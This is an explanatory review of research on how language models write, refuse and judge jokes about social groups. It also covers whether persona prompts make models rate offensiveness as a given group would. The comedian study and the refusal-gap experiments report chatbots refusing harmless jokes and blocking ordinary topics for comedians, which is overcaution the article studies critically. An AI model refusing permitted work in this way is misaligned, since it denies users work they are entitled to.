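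Dogra and colleagues argue that the stereotype probably causes the higher score, because they compared several punchlines for the same setup. But for the upvote-based comparison, they kept only the highest-scoring punchline for each setup. Each model's stereotyped and non-stereotyped jokes therefore came from different setups, and some setups may lead to better jokes than others.

Results for one model, OLMo-2 13B, also suggest that the kind of stereotype matters. Jokes with gender stereotypes had the highest average score (.780), and those with racial stereotypes had the lowest (.612). Jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it scored .746, almost the same as those with religious stereotypes (.747). Some of the apparent tendency for stereotypes to earn higher scores may therefore come from mentioning a group at all.

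The evidence that people share this preference is weak. Dogra and colleagues reused human ratings of satirical headlines written by three older models. Of the 39 GPT-4 headlines that people found funny, 8 (20.5%) contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of the other 55 (9.1%). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The other two models' headlines showed smaller differences in the same direction, and even with all three models combined, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

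### How a joke writer and a judge could reinforce each other

A judge's small preference can have a large effect if developers use its choices to train the model that writes the jokes. In an invented example, half of a model's jokes contain a stereotype. The model writes two jokes at a time, and the judge picks the funnier. When only one contains a stereotype, the judge picks that one 55% of the time.

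Stereotyped jokes then make up 52.5% of the winners. If the developer trains the model to write jokes like the winners, 52.5% of its next batch will contain stereotypes, and judging will raise the share again. After ten rounds, the share is about 73%, even though the judge's preference hasn't changed. A developer who monitored only the humour scores would see them improve.

Dogra and colleagues call this a bias amplification loop. They found the conditions for it but did not retrain any model, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. A classifier labelled about 55% of their models' jokes as stereotypical. That figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary requests, because every setup came from a stereotyped joke. Asking for humour in the style of a famous comedian raised the share to 59%.

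Asking the models not to be offensive reduced stereotyping but hardly affected toxicity. By the general-purpose model's ratings, the share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61% to 52% for OLMo-2 13B and from 61% to 44% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The share of toxic jokes fell by only one or two percentage points for each. Developers could instead have the judge score humour and harm separately, though the harm score would reflect the biases of the model that produced it.

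### Making a picture "funnier"

Asking a model to make a picture funnier can also change who appears in it. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni studied this in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025), which PsyPost describes in *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*. Two research assistants used 150 descriptions of everyday activities to generate images with ChatGPT, then asked it to make each image "funnier", producing 600 images in total. ChatGPT wrote the instructions for the image generator DALL-E, which drew the pictures.

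Older people, people with high body weight and people with visual impairments became more common in the funnier versions, often as caricatures. Racial and gender minorities became less common. The shift seemed to come mainly from DALL-E rather than from ChatGPT's text, so the audit is only indirect evidence about a language model's sense of humour.

Saumure told PsyPost that developers may overcorrect for bias about race and gender, which attract political attention, and neglect bias about age, weight and disability. The starting images complicate this explanation because none of them showed a person with high body weight, so that group's share could only stay at zero or rise. As PsyPost describes it, the audit compared only original and funnier images. A third set, made by asking for another change such as "more dramatic", would show how much of the shift was specific to humour.

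### Avoiding identity jokes but rewarding stereotypes

In the card game, models avoided jokes about identity, yet in Dogra and colleagues' study, stereotyped jokes received higher humour scores. Human audiences may enjoy such jokes more than the models in the card game do, which would explain part of this apparent conflict. The upvote-based scorer reflects Reddit users' taste, and the human players in the card game also chose identity cards at least twice as often as the models did.

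The "hilarious" labels are harder to reconcile with the card game because they came from a general-purpose language model, but the tasks were different. A model can rate a stereotyped joke highly on its own and still choose a crude joke about bodily functions over it. The categories also differed. Fettach and colleagues' identity category includes any card about race, gender or disability, even if it contains no stereotype, while Dogra and colleagues also counted stereotypes about professions.

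Saumure's explanation may account for some of the rest. If developers have trained models to be careful mainly about the most politically sensitive groups, models could avoid jokes about race while rewarding stereotypes about other groups. The low scores for racial stereotypes fit this explanation, but the high scores for gender stereotypes do not.

Researchers could test this by writing matched punchlines that stereotype people by race, gender, age or weight, and versions that mention the same groups without a stereotype. The same models could then rate each joke alone and choose between jokes in pairs. Until then, a developer who checks a joke-writing model only for racial stereotypes could easily miss a tendency to mock old or fat people.

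## Does it matter to a model who tells the joke?

The teller matters most when a joke mocks the teller's own group, because models are then much more likely to write it. Otherwise, refusals depend far more on the target than on the teller. But when models judge the intent behind a joke that is already written, they call the same words malicious more often if a White person says them to a Black person, or a wealthy person to a poor one, than the other way round.

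Most of the evidence comes from one set of experiments in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models the same requests and jokes while swapping the people involved. The models were 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, along with DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the July 2025 version of Grok 4. For judging jokes rather than writing them, Grok 4 Fast replaced Grok 4.

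### Which jokes models refuse to write

Kim and colleagues chose 33 identities in ten categories, such as race, religion, wealth and profession, and paired them within each category. They put each pair into 80 requests for a joke, with one person as the speaker and the other as the target. Half the requests stated a hostile aim, such as attacking the target for being lazy. The other half asked for something lighthearted or harmless, such as an observation about the target's spending habits. They counted any response that didn't supply the requested joke as a refusal, even if the model offered a gentler one.

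The main measure is the gap between refusal rates when the speaker and the target trade places:

gap = | refusal rate when A jokes about B − refusal rate when B jokes about A |

The table gives the gap in percentage points for the pair with the widest gap in each of six categories:

| Joke that models refused more often | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
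|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight person about a gay person | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Skinny person about a fat person | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
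| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that models refuse jokes by privileged speakers "up to 67.5% more often", but that figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. Averaged over the models other than Grok 4, the refusal rate was 52% when a software engineer joked about a janitor and 22% when a janitor joked about a software engineer. The gap is 30 percentage points, but models refused the first kind of joke about 2.4 times as often.

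As with any identity swap test, a gap of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair.

### Most of the gap comes from the target

Kim and colleagues also sent each request without naming a speaker, so readers can work out how much the speaker adds to the gap in refusal rates. In an invented example, a model refuses 70% of jokes about poor people and 20% of jokes about wealthy people when the request names no speaker. Naming a wealthy speaker raises the refusal rate for jokes about poor people to 75%, and naming a poor speaker lowers the rate for jokes about wealthy people to 15%. The gap is then 60 points, of which 50 are due to the target and 10 to the speakers.

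In the real data, naming a wealthy or poor speaker made no statistically significant difference to jokes about the other group for any of the five models. With 80 requests per condition, a change of more than about 15 points would normally have been significant, so the speakers can explain at most about 30 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 67.5 points. The rest must come from Claude refusing jokes about poor people more often, whoever tells them.

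The same holds for GPT-4o's jokes about race. Naming a White speaker raised its refusals of jokes about Black people by 10 points, a small part of the 43.8-point gap. Across all pairs of different identities, only 36 of 440 speaker effects were significant, and chance alone would produce about 22. Some effects are too large to dismiss, though, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner refusing jokes about able-bodied people 30 points less often when the speaker was blind. In general, the refusal gaps are much better evidence that models protect some targets than that they penalise privileged speakers.

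The speaker's identity made a much bigger difference when the joke was about the speaker's own group. For each of the 33 identities, at least one model refused significantly less often when the speaker shared the target's identity. GPT-4o's refusal rate for jokes about Black people fell by 35 points when the speaker was Black, and its rate for jokes about White people fell by almost as much when the speaker was White. Thai, Borgella and Sanchez found that people make a similar allowance.

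### When the same words seem malicious

In the second task, models read that one person had told another a joke, and labelled the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain. Some of the jokes came from HaHackathon and belittled a group, and another 400 mentioned no group.

Kim and colleagues scored a malicious verdict as 1, an uncertain one as 0 and a benign one as −1. For each joke, they subtracted the score when B spoke to A from the score when A spoke to B, then averaged the differences. If a model never answers "uncertain", the result is twice the difference in the share of jokes judged malicious, so 0.5 means a difference of 25 percentage points. The models rarely chose "uncertain", although they had almost no information about the people involved.

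The shares themselves are easier to read. These combine the five models:

| Speaker and listener | Subject of the joke | Judged malicious | Judged malicious with the roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied to physically disabled | No group | 46.2% | 21.4% |
| Wealthy to poor | No group | 51.5% | 31.2% |
| White to Black | No group | 39.2% | 25.6% |
| Straight to gay | No group | 32.5% | 19.8% |
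| White to Black | Chinese people | 73.1% | 44.3% |

Models also had to say which of four styles of humour the speaker intended. Exactly a quarter of the 400 jokes came from the aggressive category of their original dataset, which gives a rough check on which verdicts are wrong. Models labelled 42% of the jokes aggressive when skinny people told them to fat people, and 25% when fat people told them to skinny people. The figures for White and Black speakers were 35% and 25%. The models therefore seem to have erred more by reading too much aggression into the privileged speakers' jokes than by excusing the other speakers. The check is rough because a model could label the right number of jokes aggressive but choose the wrong ones.

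Some of the judgements seem to reflect stereotypes. Models labelled poor speakers as mocking themselves in 27.5% of cases, compared with 14.4% for wealthy speakers, though the jokes were identical and had nothing to do with money.

Kim and colleagues were surprised that the gap between White and Black speakers widened for jokes about Chinese people, because those jokes targeted neither the speaker nor the listener. Insulting jokes may be closer to the borderline, where a small effect changes more verdicts, but that can't explain the whole increase, because the odds ratio also rose. The odds of a malicious verdict were about 1.9 times as high for White speakers as for Black speakers when the joke was about no group, and about 3.4 times as high when it was about Chinese people.

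Swapping the speaker and the listener changes who is mocking Chinese people as well as who hears the joke. A model might treat a White person's joke about an Asian minority as more hostile than a Black person's, whoever hears it. Researchers could check this by keeping the White speaker and changing only the listener. The dataset also contains only 29 jokes about Chinese people, so a few unusual ones could shift the percentages.

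Grok 4 had the smallest refusal gaps in the table for every pair except White and Black people, but Grok 4 Fast judged intent about as unequally as the other models. Because these are different versions of Grok, the results only suggest that reducing refusals leaves a model's assumptions about people in place.

### Simulated listeners

In the third task, each model predicted a listener's reaction by playing the listener and replying to the joke. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well the listener took the joke and, separately, for how aware the listener seemed of its potential to offend. When a privileged speaker joked with a marginalised listener, acceptance averaged 3.07, compared with 3.65 when the roles were reversed. Awareness of offence averaged 3.57 in the first case and 3.06 in the second.

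In their abstract, Kim and colleagues call this a difference in "social harm", which is too strong. No real listener heard the jokes, and the scores measure only how critical a model's predicted replies were. When people scored a sample of the replies, their scores showed a gap in the same direction, but it was smaller for acceptance (0.78 points, compared with 1.16 in GPT-4o's scores). That supports GPT-4o's scoring of the replies, but not the assumption that a real Black or disabled listener would have written them.

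Some replies weren't in character. In one example, a model asked to play an old, blind, Mexican woman who hears a pun about a bad Mexican restaurant declined to continue. GPT-4o gave that reply 1 for acceptance and 5 for awareness, as if the woman herself had rejected the joke. Low acceptance scores may therefore partly measure how often a model refuses the task.

The results for bosses and subordinates are also hard to interpret as judgements of harm. When speakers from privileged groups joked with listeners from marginalised ones, acceptance was lowest for a subordinate joking with a boss (2.67), higher for a boss joking with a subordinate (3.17) and highest between friends (3.41). The higher score for the boss's joke may not mean that it does less harm, because subordinates have good reason to laugh at a boss's joke whether or not it hurts them.

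### Should the same joke get the same treatment?

Kim and colleagues base their test on counterfactual fairness, the principle behind identity swap tests. On this view, a model should treat equivalent jokes the same way. If a wealthy person and a poor person ask for the same harmless joke about each other, refusing only one of them penalises that person for belonging to a group. A chatbot also can't verify who is asking, so if it makes exceptions for certain speakers, anyone can claim to be one of them. To make those exceptions, it would also need to rank groups by power, and the ranking would vary from place to place. Christians greatly outnumber Hindus in the United States, but the reverse is true in India, and the same chatbot may serve both countries.

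The opposing view is that power and history change a joke's effect. Comedians distinguish "punching up" (mocking people with more power) from "punching down" (mocking people with less). A joke that poor people are lazy repeats a belief that can lose them a job or public support, while the same joke about wealthy people probably does them little harm. Ford's finding that jokes about Muslims increased discrimination while jokes about racists didn't fits this view but doesn't settle the matter, because racists are unpopular but not necessarily powerful.

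Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make the most developed case for treating groups differently. They argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because only the first repeats a stereotype. This difference matters even when a moderator would remove both remarks, because moderators also decide which cases to escalate. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model ignores group differences.

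They built eight sets of questions to test whether models recognise differences that matter. One set asks which of two phrases is more harmful, or whether they are equally harmful. For example, one phrase jokes that Africans buy food by taking out loans, and the other says the same about Europeans. Wang and colleagues count the first as more harmful. Half of the questions in each set call for different treatment and half for equal treatment, and two scores summarise the answers:

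- **Difference awareness** is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the correct group.
- **Contextual awareness** falls when the model also picks a group on questions that call for equal treatment.

Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, but also picks a group on 200 of 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment. Its difference awareness is .60 and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or .75. A model that always singled out the more disadvantaged group would do well on difference awareness but badly on contextual awareness.

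GPT-4o was almost perfect on two older fairness tests but rarely scored above .75 on these measures. On questions of value, a low score may mean only that the model disagrees with Wang and colleagues about what is harmful. They acknowledge that people can reject the values behind those questions, and that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination.

The phrases are also weak evidence about jokes. In the half of the set where the groups should be treated equally, both sentences are harmless, such as two descriptions of actors. A model could therefore do well by picking the minority group whenever it sees an insult, whether or not the insult draws on a stereotype. Wang and colleagues also removed phrases that a classifier rated as strongly ironic, because swapping the groups sometimes made those phrases more harmful than the originals. Irony is common in jokes,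 so the set leaves out many of the hardest cases.

Newer models still tend to answer such questions by treating groups alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.1, on four of these question sets in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026). They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Having models decide whether a difference was relevant before answering produced higher difference awareness than any other method in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

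The models could have made that improvement without learning when a difference matters. On the set of phrases, GLM-5.1's answer was always that different treatment was justified, although this was correct for only half of the questions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' first answers with the correct ones or with the opposite ones, the final answers on that set barely changed.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that models treated groups very differently. The format may explain this, since a multiple-choice question offers "equally harmful" as a safe option, while a model asked for a joke must either write it or not. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues' study and Wang and colleagues' study both tested GPT-4o.

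### Results that should trouble each side

Supporters of equal treatment have an obvious objection to how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled jokes about wealth. It refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than when a poor person joked about a wealthy one. Only 40 of the 80 requests in each direction were hostile, so it must have refused at least 14 requests for harmless jokes about poor people and written at least 14 hostile jokes about wealthy people.

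People who want models to treat speakers differently should still dislike refusals of harmless jokes, since they object to punching down because it is cruel. Admittedly, a harmless joke about a poor person's spending habits is harder to write than one about a wealthy person's. They should worry more about how models treat jokes that mention no group. A wealthy person who tells a poor person an ordinary pun isn't punching down, and a model that labels the pun malicious is judging the speaker. Some of these jokes are insults that could be aimed at the listener, where power might matter, but three-quarters are in gentler styles.

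Someone who thinks a White speaker's history makes a joke about Chinese people worse can defend part of the gap. But the models labelled fewer than half of these jokes malicious when a Black person told them to a White person, and Chinese people might find them just as insulting, so a rule meant to protect people with less power can protect a minority less when the speaker belongs to a different one.

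Strict equality also has a drawback, because it would require models to stop making allowances for people who joke about themselves. Developers could most easily achieve that by making models refuse more of those jokes.

Kim and colleagues take a position between the two. They want models to refuse malicious jokes in both directions and to write harmless ones in both. They don't want identical treatment in judgements of intent and impact, because the same words can mean different things from different people. They would prefer models to ask for context or answer "uncertain" more often. But their data can't show how models judge insults aimed at the powerful. They wanted to include jokes about White and rich people in the second and third tasks but found too few in existing collections.

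### Comedians who joke about themselves

Refusals that protect a group can also silence its members. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues asked 20 comedians in 2023 to write material with chatbots, mainly ChatGPT and Google's Bard. One comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about maintaining a respectful and inclusive environment. Another found that the chatbot would not write a monologue about an Asian woman but wrote one from the perspective of a White man.

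Other comedians said the chatbots removed gay language or blocked topics that matter to them. One couldn't use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to make the same point in other ways. This comedian argued that such filters are an extra hurdle for people of colour, who are more likely to need those subjects. A neutral rule against controversial words could therefore affect comedians unequally, even if it passed every identity swap test.

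These are individual experiences with old chatbots, and the study didn't measure how often each request failed. The comedians had already used AI or talked about it in their shows. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that later models are more tolerant of people joking about their own group, but no one has tested both generations of models on the comedians' original requests.

Mirowski and colleagues suggest that communities of comedians should set the standards for models they use, because one global standard can't fit every audience. They also caution that a chatbot, unlike a comedian, can't claim membership of a group or answer to an audience for an offensive joke. One comedian complained that the chatbot had "no idea how to punch up or punch down". Even if a model learned the difference, an audience might not accept the joke from a machine.

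### What OpenAI's rules allow

The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 27, 2025 version bans hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and demeaning language (OpenAI, 2025). The rule does not mention the speaker's identity or the target's power, and its examples protect majorities as well as minorities. The model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, and should leave "no white people" out of an advertisement for a roommate.

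OpenAI's written rules favour equal treatment. The GPT-4o version that Kim and colleagues tested is more than a year older than these rules, so the large gap in how it treated jokes about Black and White people isn't evidence that OpenAI's current models break the rules.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about wealth and profession, where Kim and colleagues found some of the widest gaps. The list of protected characteristics names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, then ends in "etc." In another example from the rules, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and refusing would break the rules. But he is asking for jokes about himself, so the example doesn't settle whether a model should write a cruel joke about janitors for a software engineer.

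The ban has no exception for comedy or for members of the targeted group. OpenAI does allow hateful material in critical or educational contexts, and it lets the model edit or translate text supplied by users. Under a literal reading, the model could not write a joke around a reclaimed slur for a gay comedian, but it could correct the grammar of a joke the comedian had already written.

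## Can a prompt make a model judge as another group would?

So far, prompts have not reliably made models judge as another group would. Telling a model to answer as a member of some group often changes its answers, but when it judges offensiveness, the change brings its answers closer to those of White annotators more often than to those of Black annotators. Irrelevant facts about the supposed annotator can change the answers just as much.

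In sociodemographic prompting, researchers ask a model to judge a text as a member of a particular group would. A typical prompt might read: "You are a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree. How offensive is this comment, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive)?" Researchers may instead ask how a Black person would rate the comment. If the technique worked, a platform could learn what a group thinks of a post without recruiting anyone from that group.

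Describing a group in the prompt can change a model's rating without bringing it closer to that group's rating. Suppose Black annotators rate a comment 2.3 on average, and a model rates it 2 when the prompt names no group. If the model answers 3 when the prompt describes a Black annotator, its rating has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 0.3 to 0.7. A study that measures only the change in ratings can't detect this increase in error.

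### Star signs and house numbers

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on POPQUORN's 1,500 Reddit comments and 3,717 of its work emails. They kept three human ratings of each text, chosen at random. The models rated the comments for offensiveness and the emails for politeness, using three kinds of prompt:

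- Demographic prompts gave the gender, race, age, occupation and education of a real annotator.
- Placebo prompts gave a random height, star sign, house number and favourite colour, and something the person enjoyed, such as sleep.
- Neutral prompts described a person of any gender, race and so on, or no person at all.

The models' ratings under neutral prompts show their default perspective. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. For politeness, the gaps were 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude. Each comparison uses a single annotator's rating, so the gaps can't come from averaging more White ratings than Black ones.

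Both models' offensiveness ratings were also further from those of older people, by about 0.01 points per year of age. Because that figure is rounded, the gap between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old could be from 0.2 to 0.6 points, so age may matter more than race. The models' politeness ratings were furthest from those of people without a high-school diploma, but that group gave only 76 of the 11,151 ratings. Together, all the annotators' characteristics explained less than 2% of the variation in how far a model's ratings were from an annotator's.

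The next table shows how far the other prompts moved the answers from the neutral ones, on average, in points on the five-point scale:

| Task and model | Demographic prompts | Placebo prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The irrelevant facts shifted both models' judgements of offensiveness more than the demographic facts did. Some of this shift is probably random, because Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment once with default settings, under which a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeating a neutral prompt would show how much of the shift is due to chance.

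They still conclude that demographic prompts have more systematic effects, because the size of the change depended on the profile. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.29 points with non-binary profiles, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women. But only 124 ratings involved a non-binary profile, and the star signs produced almost as wide a spread, from 0.21 for Gemini to 0.29 for Cancer. Claude's politeness ratings are better evidence. The change in them grew fairly steadily with the profile's age, from 0.16 points for the youngest to 0.26 for the oldest, and no placebo detail had a similar effect.

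Schäfer and colleagues also treat a small change in the answers as a sign that a profile is close to the model's default, but it could equally mean that the model made little use of the profile. Claude's offensiveness ratings moved about as far for Black profiles (0.15) as for White ones (0.16), although its neutral answers matched those of Black annotators less well than those of White annotators. The study didn't test whether demographic prompts brought the model's answers closer to those of the people described.

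### Rewording the question

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the profile. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and political stance. Adding profiles changed more than 80% of one small model's answers on one dataset. Most models in that family did no better than guessing, so their answers may simply have been unstable. Across the study, models that changed their answers more did not improve more.

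Beck and colleagues then paraphrased the instruction but kept the profiles the same. This changed up to 35% of the answers from OPT-IML, an open model. On the two hate-speech datasets, it changed only 2% and 4% of the answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Profiles raised accuracy in some tests, by up to eight percentage points. This is weak evidence that the models took on anyone's perspective, because only two of the seven datasets came with their annotators' real profiles. For the other five, the researchers borrowed profiles from one of those two. The borrowed profiles contained no information about the people who had labelled the data, yet OPT-IML's accuracy on one toxicity dataset rose from 58% to 64% with them.

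Voting may explain part of that gain. Beck and colleagues compared a majority vote of the answers from five profiles with a single answer given without a profile. A vote among five answers often beats one answer, whatever the profiles. When they used real profiles to predict individual annotators' labels, without voting, the two best models gained only one to four points and were still wrong more than half the time.

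### Closer to some groups than to others

A more direct test compares the model's answers with the named group's own ratings. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, did this for nine models, including several from 2024 that they added in a revision. They asked, for example, how offensive a White person would find a POPQUORN comment, and measured how far the answer was from White annotators' average. The table gives the change in error for five of the models when the prompt named the group. A negative number means that the answers moved closer, and an asterisk means that the change was not statistically significant:

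| Model | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4 | +0.01* | +0.06* | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0.00* |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.04* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.06 | +0.27 | +0.11 |

Naming White people significantly reduced the error for eight of the nine models. Naming Black people reduced it for three, increased it for three and made no significant difference for the rest.

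GPT-3.5's improvement for Black annotators is less impressive than it looks. The model gave no valid rating for 71% of comments when the prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 23% for a White person and 1% when it named no group. If the analysis leaves out the unrated comments, the improvement applies only to the 29% that GPT-3.5 rated, which were probably milder.

Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar split in newer models. When the prompt described a Black annotator, instruction-tuned models' judgements of offensiveness moved about 0.3 points further from Black annotators' answers. Describing a woman or an Asian annotator moved them about 0.14 points further from those groups' answers. Combining two characteristics didn't help, and describing a Black woman widened the gap most, by about 0.35 points.

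The losses don't seem to depend on one phrasing of the prompt. In a second version, an interviewer asked about the annotator's background and the model's scripted answers gave the profile. With this prompt, the instruction-tuned models' judgements moved further from those of every group. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but profiles helped them no more than they helped smaller ones. Base models moved closer to every group on average, so instruction tuning may cause the losses.

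### How much could a profile help?

A model that used every demographic profile perfectly might still gain little, because demographics explain little of the variation in how people rate a text. Hu and Collier (2024) measured this in ten datasets of human ratings in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*. For offensiveness in POPQUORN, differences between comments explained about 29% of the variation and annotators' demographics explained 2.9%, leaving 68% unexplained.

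By these figures, someone who already knew a comment's average offensiveness rating could reduce their typical error in predicting an annotator's rating by only about 2% if they also knew the annotator's demographics. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes that the effects of each characteristic add together.

Knowing people's attitudes in addition to their demographics didn't always help much. In the data from Sap and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes*, the two together explained 4.5% of the variation in individual ratings. The 33% reported earlier for racist beliefs applied to averages over several posts, not to single ratings.

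Adding annotators' demographic profiles to prompts brought correspondingly small gains. For irony in the EPIC dataset, where demographics explained about 9% of the variation in annotations, profiles raised chance-corrected agreement with individual annotators from .12 to .20 for a 2023 version of GPT-4 but lowered it from .18 to .14 for GPT-3.5. On toxicity and politeness, profiles helped most when annotators disagreed often but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

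Models can make good use of a more informative profile. Hu and Collier also used an American survey in which demographics, attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variation in how people voted for president in 2012. Across 21 survey questions, the best models' answers captured up to 81% of the variation that a regression could explain. When a profile explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often captured almost none of it. Most datasets on offence are in that range, so the poor results there may be due to the profiles as much as the models.

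### Why the studies seem to disagree

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic prompts influence a model in a structured way, while Sun and colleagues conclude that the technique doesn't yet work. Both studies used POPQUORN, and they can both be right because Schäfer and colleagues measured how the prompts changed the model's answers from its own neutral answer, while Sun and colleagues measured how far the answers were from a group's ratings.

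The choice of metric also makes the results harder to interpret. Schäfer and colleagues averaged the size of the changes in ratings and ignored their direction. A profile that raised half the ratings by one point and lowered the rest by the same amount would appear to have a large effect, even though the model's average rating stayed the same. Beck and colleagues usually compared answers with a majority label, which can't show whether a profile brought the model closer to a minority's view.

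The data also limits what a study can detect, because POPQUORN often has only one Black annotator per comment. The "group average" in Sun and colleagues' test may therefore be one person's opinion. That noise could hide a modest improvement, but it doesn't easily explain why the error grew by 0.31 points for Mistral. Sun and colleagues' profiles named one characteristic at a time, while Schäfer and colleagues' profiles gave five, so a change that Schäfer and colleagues report for Black profiles may partly come from the ages or jobs in the same prompts.

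None of these studies both tested a placebo profile and compared the model's judgements with the group's own ratings, so an improvement might come from adding personal details of any kind to the prompt.

### Naming a country

The same gap affects the most encouraging result, which concerns countries. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) used CREHate posts, which people in five countries had labelled as hateful or not. They told GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, an open model, that each post came from a particular country, then compared the answers with that country's labels. Naming the country increased FlanT5-XXL's agreement with annotators in all five countries. GPT-3.5 still matched American, British and Australian annotators better than those in Singapore and South Africa.

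Masud and colleagues recommend adding a post's country to moderation prompts, but they compared prompts naming the correct country only with prompts naming no country. If naming Australia improved FlanT5-XXL's agreement with Singaporean judgements as much as naming Singapore did, the model wouldn't be applying Singaporean norms. The model was also told where the post was written, not asked how people in that country would judge it.

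Masud and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's labels changed with the identity it was given. It labelled 46% of posts as hateful when told to be a man, 54% as a woman and 58% as a non-binary person. It labelled 56% as hateful when told to be a White person and 64% as a Black person. The researchers compared these answers only with the majority label, so the results do not show whether the model's labels as a Black person were closer to Black annotators' views.

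How the prompt introduced the person mattered more than the person's identity. When the prompt claimed that someone from the group had already labelled the post as not hateful, FlanT5-XXL flagged at most 3% of posts, whichever group it named. When the prompt told the model to be that person, it flagged 19% to 31%.

### Better prompts and combined answers

In January 2026, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, tried to improve the prompts themselves. They took posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and predicted the labels given by eight groups, such as Asian men and Black women. Eight open models answered each of four prompts:

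- The default prompt described an expert in language and named no group.
- The persona prompt asked the model to imagine being, for example, a Black woman.
- The value-profile prompt described the group's values, which Gemini 1.5 Pro had inferred from 14 posts and the group's labels for them.
- The optimised prompt started from the persona prompt, which GPT-4o repeatedly criticised and rewrote to improve accuracy on labelled examples.

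The plain persona prompt significantly beat the default in 34 of the 64 combinations of model and group, and did worse in seven. The optimised prompt beat the default in 43 and did worse in five. These results are better than most earlier studies reported, but the prompts' wording may partly explain them. All four prompts defined an offensive post as one that could offend anyone, while the persona prompt also asked how the imagined person would feel. A post can offend somebody without offending the imagined person, so that question alone could make a model flag fewer posts as offensive.

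Models did tend to flag fewer posts with the persona prompts. This would improve results for Asian men, who labelled 37% of their posts offensive, and worsen them for Hispanic women, who labelled 65% of theirs. The persona prompt improved results for Asian men in seven of eight models but for Hispanic women in only one. The groups in between fit this pattern less well, so a general drop in flagging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

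Atil and colleagues then trained a small classifier to turn a model's four answers into one verdict. It significantly beat the optimised prompt in 44 of the 64 combinations and did worse in one. Its gain over the best single prompt for each model and group was much smaller, averaging only about .01 in F1 for seven of the eight models. But nobody knows in advance which prompt will be best, so the classifier mainly helps to avoid a bad choice.

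Four yes-or-no answers can form only 16 patterns. For each pattern, the classifier in effect learns whether the group's annotators usually called such posts offensive. The classifier may therefore gain some of its advantage by learning how often a group flags posts, without getting better at identifying which posts offend that group.

The classifier also needs labels from the group, which sociodemographic prompting was supposed to make unnecessary. It used 30% of each group's labels for training and validation. A developer with that many labels could fine-tune a model on them, and *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models match people better than prompted ones do. Small groups are also a problem. The corpus has only 471 labels from Native American men, about as many as the average annotator supplied, so these labels may come from one or two people.

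### Do the prompts produce stereotypes?

Critics object that a model told to answer as a Black woman may draw on what other people believe about Black women. *Beyond Demographics* cites earlier work warning of "caricature and misportrayal of social groups". Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by comparing how far each profile moved a model's ratings with how far the corresponding group's real ratings differ from the average.

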